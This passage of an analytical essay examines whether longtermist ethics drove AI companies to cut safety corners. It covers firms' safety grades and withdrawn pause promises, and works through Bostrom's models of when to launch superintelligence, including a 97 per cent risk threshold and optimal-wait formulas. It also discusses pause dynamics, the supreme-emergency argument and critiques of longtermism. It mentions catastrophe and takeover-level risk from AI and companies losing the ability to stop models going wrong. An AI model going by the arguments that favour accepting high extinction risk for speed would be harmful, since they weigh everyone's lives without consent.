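Companies mentioned rivals mainly when they changed a general rule, while journalists and employees were usually the ones who blamed competition for a particular hurried release. This may be because a company can present a rule about careless rivals as prudent, but would be embarrassed to admit that it had rushed a test to beat Google.

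Rapid progress was a reason both for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause and for OpenAI to pause. Believing that artificial general intelligence is near can therefore lead to either haste or caution, probably depending on whether managers are thinking about what a competitor will do or what their own models might do.

None of the companies justified any of these decisions by citing the number of people who might live in the far future. Altman and Brockman came closest in November 2026, when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up "humanity's control over its own future", and they used this to argue for limits.

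The missing appeals are only weak evidence about motives. A manager who cared mostly about distant generations might not say so because it sounds strange to customers, and would be just as unlikely to admit in a safety report to caring mostly about revenue. Private records are better evidence, and Brockman's 2017 notes were about wealth and control.

### Developers with and without longtermist ties

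Anthropic has the closest ties to longtermism. Many of its early staff and investors came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which longtermism has been influential. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, led its first large funding round. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. But Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify as an effective altruist, and managers may not share their investors' beliefs.

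OpenAI's ties to effective altruism were looser and grew weaker. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Two board members with links to the movement helped to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and both left the board when he returned a few days later. Musk recommended a book on longtermism in 2022 as "a close match for my philosophy", but this is little evidence about the people who decided when to release Grok 4. Google as a whole had no strong connection to the movement, and Meta had even less of one. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity.

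Safety grades from July 2025 suggest that longtermism was not the main cause of corner-cutting. If it were, one would expect Anthropic to be the least careful of these companies and Meta among the most careful. Independent experts recruited by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades may favor Anthropic, because Tallinn also co-founded the institute and the grading rewards published policies, which Anthropic produces in large numbers. But the late and missing reports support the same conclusion, since Google, Meta and xAI all had lapses that can be explained without longtermism.

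This does not show that longtermism makes a company careful. The comparison covers only five companies, which differ in age, size and leadership as well as ethics. Anthropic also withdrew the clearest promise any of them had made. Concern about existential risk may have led people at Anthropic to write a stricter rule, and later given them a reason to think they must not fall behind.

California's 2024 safety bill would have bound all the companies, though not a rival that did no business in the state, so their responses indicated their attitude to binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. Musk also supported it, but a year later his company xAI had one of the worst records on safety reports. Support for the bill therefore did not reliably predict how careful a company would be voluntarily.

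OpenAI has since moved towards supporting binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, called for compulsory national safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. A company that has already taken similar precautions alone can more easily support rules that bind everyone, so the shift is consistent with both a real change of view and a wish to hold competitors to the same requirements.

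The comparison depends on cases that became public. OpenAI appears most often, but it may attract more reporters and have more former employees willing to talk. Some Chinese developers have promised little, so they have few promises to break. Much restraint probably also goes unreported, because a developer that abandons a dangerous model need not announce it. A developer that does announce a cancellation may hope to look responsible or to advertise how powerful its models are.

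These companies also compete for many of the same customers, researchers and computer chips. Even the most careful of them needs revenue to pay for its next model, so their records cannot show how a developer with longtermist beliefs and no competitors would behave.

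## 2003 to 2026: what far-future and present-centred ethics say about speed

AI companies have not publicly cited later generations as a reason for dropping or keeping safety measures. Critics nevertheless suspect that an ethics centred on the far future encourages haste, because it seems to make every year of delay an enormous loss. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, considered that idea in 2003 and concluded that such an ethics was a reason for patience.

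### Why a longtermist should wait

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many possible lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He supposed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be far larger. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible may therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

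Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner, and he summed up their duty as "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, he reasoned, while anything we do now will probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

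Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who cares about people who already exist but not about creating more of them. If nobody alive today could live to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. That would be a huge disaster, though one comparable to world poverty or disease. But if technology might let present people live enormously long lives, it has to arrive before they die. He wrote that this utilitarian should therefore care more about speed, and weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

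### The 97 per cent threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published 23 years later, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting view of that second kind of utilitarian and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and likens it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance.

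In his first model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

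Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. In November 2026 International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported the figure as something Bostrom says AI could achieve, though it called the estimate theoretical. Bostrom derived the figure from present death rates and did not show that AI could stop ageing.

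### How long to wait

A patient may also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe over time, while people go on dying of other causes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch were today, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that chance. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

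*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, so that *r* is about 0.051. The expression is then about 1.57, its logarithm is 0.45, and the best wait is about 8.8 years.

Under the formula, waiting another year makes sense as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. The risk people should finally accept therefore depends on how fast research is going, not on how dangerous AI was at the start.

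| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch after any wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 32% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Long waits make sense only when AI starts out very dangerous and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk. In one case in the table, humanity waits 14 years and then accepts a 69 per cent chance that everyone dies.

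The formula exaggerates the loss from a short delay because it applies a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year from the start. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but over the next few years the loss from waiting would be only about a third of what the formula gives.

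He also tests other assumptions. Caring less about distant years usually lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries count for less. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. Allowing for people's caution lengthens it somewhat, since few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence could lengthen it a great deal. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving them extra weight shortens the wait.

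The answer changes much more if what matters is humanity's survival. The only drawback of delay is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end humanity's prospects in the meantime. Suppose that these dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year and that superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of about 64 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 2 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of decline, Bostrom's person-affecting formula gives a wait of 9 years, when the risk is still 32 per cent.

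*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives similar results. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people who valued their own survival to accept more risk. Spreading better safety techniques might then fail to reduce existential risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

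### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can test it and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to advance very rapidly at first, for some weeks or months, then fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reflects scenarios in which it is worth building AGI faster to reach that productive stage sooner and then pausing. This extra speed helps only in some of his scenarios, but in many the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

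This advice is useful only if the builder can still stop at the end. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that nobody knows who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that is six months ahead and can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower catches up. That catch-up time is an assumption of the model and has not been measured.

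A pause also has to improve safety to be worthwhile. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the protection gained from research during a pause with the danger that existing AI systems could cause a disaster in that time. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only prolongs people's exposure to that danger.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants the companies to stop much earlier. In Patel's (2026) summary of his view, *Paul Christiano*, they should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal superintelligence during its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

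Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

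### Objections to counting only the living

The paper shocked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose views on AI owe a great deal to Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

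Häggström also objects that people care about more than their own well-being. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom has answered similar criticisms online. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is his own view all things considered, but that it might still deserve some weight when someone unsure which ethical theory is right makes a decision. He thought that working out the trade-offs of an operation did not take the decision away from the patient. He agreed that people might well quote the paper misleadingly, and said he might never write the companion study of how to minimise existential risk.

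Another critic drew on a footnote where Bostrom says the chance of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Killing 97 per cent of people for certain, so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, would give the same average lifespan as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that it would make people's fates very unequal. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is a weaker defence for those who would launch the AI, because they would be doing more than allowing it.

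Even modest concern for later generations greatly changes Bostrom's results. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent a year, people would live another 774 years on average. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 per cent.

Bostrom argues that the person-affecting view describes governments' behaviour better than strict concern for all possible people does, and governments do spend far more on existing people than on people not yet conceived. But hardly any politician would think human extinction was bad only because it shortened the lives of current voters.

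### How much the size of the stakes matters

Bostrom's models have a single decision-maker, who chooses when to launch. A builder with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do. Suppose the builder judges only by consequences. Racing is then better if

(*p*A − *p*R) · *V* + *B* > *c*,

where *p*A is the chance of catastrophe if the builder abstains, *p*R is the chance if it races, *V* is the value a catastrophe would destroy, *B* is the gain from having the technology earlier, and *c* is the harm done by the means, such as the radioactive iodine that Hanford released.

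Some experts think *p*R is very high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though not specifically for a race.

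This example assumes a 50 per cent risk that racing kills everyone, and counts only the 8 billion people now alive. If a slightly more careless rival would otherwise win, abstaining might raise the risk to 50.1 per cent, so racing would save 8 million lives on average. If there is no such rival and abstaining would lower the risk to 40 per cent, racing would cause 800 million more deaths on average. The risk of racing is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on what one believes about the rival.

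Belief in a rival can also change *V*, because someone who expects the rival to set up a permanent dictatorship will count that as a catastrophe too. Adding future people to *V* makes the first term larger but doesn't change its sign. It strengthens the case for racing when the rival is dangerous and for holding back when the rival is imaginary. A longtermist who is wrong about the rival therefore makes a worse mistake, by their own standards, than someone who counts only the living.

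Eight million lives would outweigh almost any harm done to save them. Even without counting anybody unborn, a manager who believed in that 0.001 could justify a shortcut that killed thousands of people. But a shortcut that makes the manager's own AI more dangerous also raises *p*R, and an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point would cancel the whole benefit.

Counting future people makes more difference when the change in risk is tiny. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies a future of at least 10 quadrillion lives.

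| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Lives saved on average, counting 8 billion people | Lives saved on average, counting 10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |

A plan that would kill a thousand people to achieve the smallest of these reductions fails if only the living count, but passes easily if future people count too. Counting future people also changes the answer for a large reduction if achieving it would kill enough people, such as 50 million for a reduction of 1 in 1,000. In practice nobody can estimate the effect of an AI project to within one part in 100 million, or even be confident whether such a small effect is good or bad. The American and Soviet governments were often wrong about much larger questions, such as whether a rival had a weapons programme at all.

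The gain from speed, *B*, matters mostly to people who put the living first. If superintelligence ended all deaths from disease, ageing and accidents, getting it a year earlier would save up to 62 million people. Measured in lives, that gain would justify about 0.8 percentage points of extra catastrophic risk, even with no rival. For a longtermist, a year is a tiny part of the future, so nearly any extra risk outweighs the gain.

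### Supreme emergency

People can also defend breaking grave rules without adding up lives. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, discusses a "supreme emergency", in which a country may do things the rules of war normally forbid. His main example is the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when it seemed the only way to strike back at the Nazis. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* limits this exemption to a victim of aggression that is about to lose, and whose defeat would be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of human rights.

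The argument concerns the survival of a community that exists now. Britain in 1940 came close to meeting its conditions, so a British scientist could have used the argument to defend building a bomb against Hitler. The argument also has a stopping condition, which the Manhattan Project lacked. Walzer thought most of the British bombing came after the emergency had passed, and that the bombing of Hiroshima did not meet the conditions.

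An AI company that fears a competitor doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a government that thinks China may build AGI first. In a preface written after the invasion of Iraq, Walzer argued that a state using force must respond to the evil others are doing, not the evil they are capable of. The United States had justified that war partly by claiming that Iraq had weapons, which it turned out not to have. Walzer also argued that leaders have no right to be optimistic about how much harm a war will do when other people will bear the risks. Racing to build AI also puts people at risk who had no say in it, although it is not war.

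Fear can make almost anyone think the exemption applies to them. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could use the same argument. If American and Chinese leaders each believed the other side's AI would destroy their way of life, both could claim an emergency. The philosopher Nathan Colaner notes that the supreme emergency doctrine makes just war theory seem to contradict itself, since armies may never target civilians and yet sometimes may.

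### Whether longtermism excuses harm

Peter Singer, whose writing inspired effective altruism, warned in 2021 that people who judge everything by its effect on extinction risk may see present suffering as trivial and excuse almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. Singer did not think that people who hold this view today would support atrocities, but he noted that Marx had not supported them either. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now.

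The same year Torres, a former longtermist, called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, because such a large goal can seem to justify nearly any harm. Torres also pointed to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom said countries should be ready, as a last resort, to use pre-emptive force against an existential threat.

Häggström had raised the problem in a 2016 book, where he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point literally. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that a madman somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon, with a one in a million chance of success. A president who followed the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany. If only living people count, this would kill more than 80 million Germans to save 8,000 lives on average. Counting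 10 quadrillion future people reverses the answer in this case, because removing the risk would then save 10 billion lives on average.

Longtermists reply that they can hold a view about which outcomes matter without accepting every way of achieving them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned readers that high stakes tempt people to do whatever it takes, and told them never to act without integrity. William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. A nuclear attack on Germany, for example, could start a war more likely to end humanity than the madman was. These replies are sensible, but they depend on longtermists keeping to the rules under pressure.

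Sam Bankman-Fried is the strongest case for the critics. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave large sums to longtermist projects, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. In 2022 he told an interviewer that, with some reservations, he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. His colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with his utilitarianism. If so, he was already willing to break rules for any large enough benefit, near or distant. He also wanted money and influence, so his case doesn't show how much the philosophy contributed.

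There is little direct research on whether longtermists are more willing than other people to accept harmful means. The most relevant evidence comes from a questionnaire that Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018. It separately measured two parts of utilitarian thinking: concern for everyone's welfare, including that of strangers, and willingness to harm an innocent person for a greater good. Among ordinary people the two were largely separate. People with more concern for strangers tended to have more empathy, while those more willing to do harm tended to have less. This counts against the idea that wide moral concern generally makes people ruthless. But the study was not about longtermists, and a questionnaire can't show what people would do if they ran a company.

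### Money and influence

Longtermist institutions also affected the AI race through their funding. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI ever received. Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant probably helped OpenAI grow in its early years, but OpenAI already had other rich backers and soon raised billions from Microsoft, so the race would probably have happened without it.

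FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, which was most of that funding round. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that has received money from Open Philanthropy, advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The charity and the funders hoped to make AI safer, but the companies also gained capital and talented staff to build it.

Ideas may have mattered more than money. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) names Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman among Bostrom's admirers. Altman praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. The book was a warning, but it also popularised the idea that the first superintelligence might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to fear a rival, whether or not they care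 about the far future.

The book did not predict that superintelligence was about to arrive. Even in 2020, a well-known forecast from Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by around 2050. Longtermist organisations did a great deal to persuade people that AGI was possible and worth preparing for. Some of their members later forecast that it would arrive within a few years, as did company heads with products to sell. By then, AI was improving quickly enough to persuade people who had never read Bostrom.
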